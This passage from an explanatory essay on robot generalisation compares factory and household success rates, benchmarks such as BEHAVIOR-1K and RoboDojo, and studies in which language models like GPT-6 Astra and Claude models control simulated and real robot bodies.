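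Adapting to a new body is a separate difficulty. One robot can't simply download another's skill, as Wai-keung Fung, who teaches robotics at Cardiff Metropolitan University, explains in *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (2026). A robot arm bolted to a table can reach forward safely, but a humanoid making the same movement may have to shift its hips and feet to avoid falling over. Knowledge of what a shirt looks like and where its shoulders are can transfer, but the receiving robot still has to work out how to fold the shirt with its own joints and cameras.

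People also have to learn to control an unfamiliar body or machine, such as an artificial hand or an excavator. Few people would say that someone lacks general intelligence because she needs lessons to operate an excavator. A robot's failure with a new body therefore counts against its generality only if the robot learns much more slowly than a person would.

### Why success in a factory doesn't predict success in a kitchen

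In November 2026, Google DeepMind reported a 96% success rate for a humanoid robot working in two Mercedes-Benz factories, in Hungary and Germany. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026), the robot took loose metal brackets out of bins and placed them in trays in the order each car needed. It ran a new model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, and the company described the work as a pilot test.

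The robot's body and task were familiar. The head of Apptronik, which makes the robot, said the models had improved greatly in a few more weeks of training and lost very little performance when they moved to the factory. The move shows some ability to cope with a new place. But a factory can arrange for parts to arrive in predictable positions, as Fung points out, while people and pets constantly rearrange a home.

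DeepMind's own figures for a wider range of tasks are lower. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that the previous model, on the same type of robot, picked up objects from a table 68.4% of the time and from the floor 45.7% of the time. With different hands, it succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. DeepMind says the new model's success rate is 30 to 100% higher, depending on the task. If the floor rate rose by half, it would be about 69%, still far below the 96% in the factories.

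Carolina Parada, who leads robotics at DeepMind, said developers have to choose between making a robot as accurate as possible in particular situations and making it able to do many tasks, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*. Errors also accumulate in long chores. A robot that got each step right 96% of the time and couldn't recover from mistakes would finish a twenty-step chore only 44% of the time.

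Simulated tests have a similar problem. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* warns that a robot trained and tested in the same simulator may score highly only because it has memorised the setting. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid this by testing robots in simulated scenes that are entirely separate from the training data.

Success rates vary widely between tests. Bug's *Humanoidni roboti ne uspijevaju dovršiti skoro 90 posto kućanskih zadataka*, a Croatian report on Stanford's 2026 AI Index, says the best systems succeeded almost 90% of the time on the RLBench benchmark but only 12.4% of the time on BEHAVIOR-1K, which is based on 1,000 household activities. The gap probably has to do with the length and variety of the household tasks. Some reports implied that it was a difference between simulated and real robots, but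 both benchmarks are simulations.

### Language models in charge of a body

Robot companies train their models on movement. Researchers have also tried putting a general language model in charge of a robot, which is a better test of whether broad competence carries over to the physical world. In Google's 2022 SayCan project, a language model broke a request into steps the robot could already perform. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* gives the example of cleaning up a spill, where a model would choose to fetch a rag rather than a placemat.

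In 2025, Andon Labs ran a test called Butter-Bench, in which language models controlled a robot vacuum cleaner and attempted tasks involved in delivering butter to someone. The best model completed 40% of the tasks, while people averaged 95%. The models did worst at planning routes with several steps and at understanding what the people around them expected. Poor manual dexterity can't explain those failures because the robot had no hands.

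Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, from November 2025, is an agent based on the company's Gemini model that plays three-dimensional video games with a keyboard and mouse. It followed instructions in games it had not been trained on, including a survival game about Vikings, and did better in them than its predecessor. It could also act in worlds that another model had just generated. The places and many of the objects were new, but the controls were much the same and people stated the goals. Players can usually pick up an object in a game by pressing a key, so the results are better evidence about understanding than about physical control. DeepMind acknowledged that SIMA 2 had trouble with long tasks and remembered only recent events.

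By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra could steer a robot arm directly by specifying the positions its gripper should move to. An OpenAI employee had it copy a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with paintbrushes, and the fifth attempt was remarkably good. Astra also briefly led the rankings on *RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark that includes eight tasks with unfamiliar instructions. The benchmark's training data includes the skills those tasks need, so the tasks test new combinations of familiar skills.

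*Understanding Robots* found that Astra did extremely well on tasks that required knowledge, such as arranging numbered tiles to make the largest possible number, but struggled with precise movements. The best specialised robot models had the opposite strengths. Astra came first partly because enough of the 42 simulated tasks required knowledge. The ranking therefore depends on how one weights understanding against control, much as Chilson and Schwitzgebel would predict.

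Artificial Analysis's tests with a simulated humanoid, which Astra's successor controlled successfully in 61 of 100 attempts, show the same split. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that all nine models got full marks for walking through a warehouse without disturbing the packages. The rooms and lighting in the scored attempts were new, but the models had practised every task with the same body, and a separate controller kept the robot balanced. The models had persistent trouble with grasping. Whenever one put a box on a shelf, it had squeezed the box between the robot's palms instead of closing the robot's fingers around it.

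Pressing a box between the palms is a sensible way to compensate for a weak grip, and arguably evidence of physical understanding. A separate experiment with a breakable dish is harder to interpret. The researchers told the models that the dish was fragile, but seven of the nine broke it at least once. The models may not have controlled the hand well enough to act on this warning, or they may not have worked out which movements would be gentle.

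### What limits robots now

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), published with Anthropic, comes closest to separating these explanations. The study gave the same language models several robot bodies and several ways to control each one. A model might set the joint forces itself, write a program to set them, or supervise a robot model that could already control the robot's movement.

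When the language models had to move a simulated arm themselves, they completed at most 5.5% of a set of kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. None of them got a collapsed humanoid to stand up. Slow reactions can't explain these failures, because the researchers paused the simulation while the models generated their responses. In real time, balancing a legged robot would take about 83 decisions a second, but the models could make only one every few seconds.

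The models did far better on the kitchen tasks when they supervised MolmoAct, a model trained to control robot arms. MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the language model could accept, change or replace it. On 40 familiar tasks, MolmoAct did better alone than with any of the language models, mostly because they interfered too much. But on three new tasks in familiar scenes, MolmoAct failed every time by itself, while several language models made some progress with it and one, Claude Mythos Preview, completed a substantial share. Three tasks are very few, but these results are what one would expect if broad understanding mainly helps with new tasks.

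The researchers also tested the models' sight. Maps showing the distance to everything in view made little difference, but a cursor that the model could move to get an object's name and distance helped a great deal. For a walking robot, a compass helped most. Berman and colleagues conclude that the models mainly needed to know where things were and which way they themselves were facing, rather than another view of the scene.

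Their tests of a real four-legged robot support the same conclusion. No model could guide it through one lap of the office corridors by sight. One steered it towards a reflection of the target table in a glass door. Another treated a bin to the left of a mark on the camera image as safely out of the way, and the robot walked into it and dragged it along for a couple of metres. The robot could already walk, so these were failures to understand a physical situation.

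The models learned from practice, at least over short periods. In a new game like pinball, the later Claude models began no better than earlier ones but improved more on later tries. Mythos Preview learned a simple L-shaped route after one practice run. But on a longer course, neither it nor Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded even once after twenty practice runs.

The table below shows four comparisons from other experiments that changed only one part of a system. The humanoid's score includes partial credit, and the bottle test comes from a group called Robocurve.

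| What changed | Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on recordings of human behaviour | Chores in unfamiliar homes | 9% | 56% |
| A cursor that names objects and gives distances | Kitchen tasks with a simulated arm | 6% | 32% |
| Control software that needs fewer pauses | Standing up three bottles with real arms | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| A newer language model, GPT-6.2 Astra instead of GPT-6 Astra | Ten tasks with a simulated humanoid | 46.1 points | 71.0 points |

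Robots evidently have no single bottleneck, since more data, better position information, faster control and a better model each helped while the robot's body stayed the same. The bottle test provides the weakest evidence, because under the statistical method NVIDIA recommends, ten successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 69%. The effect on speed is clearer, as the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4 with no change to the language model.

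Many robot makers think the main problem is data. Xinrui Bi of AgiBot told AFP that robots can't yet run fully on their own at scale "because there is not enough data" (The Straits Times, *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can’t multitask*). Companies are now filming people as they cook at home or work in textile factories. Simulation may be a cheaper source of data. Ai2, a research institute in Seattle, says that robot models it trained entirely in simulation worked on real robots without further training. If this works for a wide range of tasks, the shortage of recordings will matter less, but someone will still have to decide which situations to simulate.

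Hardware is harder to assess, because a robot may fail either because its hands are poor or because its software controls them poorly. Having a person operate the robot remotely helps to distinguish these causes. In 2024, Tesla's humanoids served drinks at a party, apparently with people controlling them from elsewhere. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) concludes that the hardware was good enough to tend bar but the software was not. The hardware can't be good enough for every job, since a remote operator who can't feel what the robot is touching will struggle with some.

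The same idea could give a much better test of understanding. Researchers could have a person and a language model each control the same robot in the same unfamiliar kitchen, with the same cameras and ready-made movements, and make the person wait several seconds between commands, as the model has to. If the person could still make coffee and the model could not, neither the robot's hands nor the delay between commands would explain the difference.
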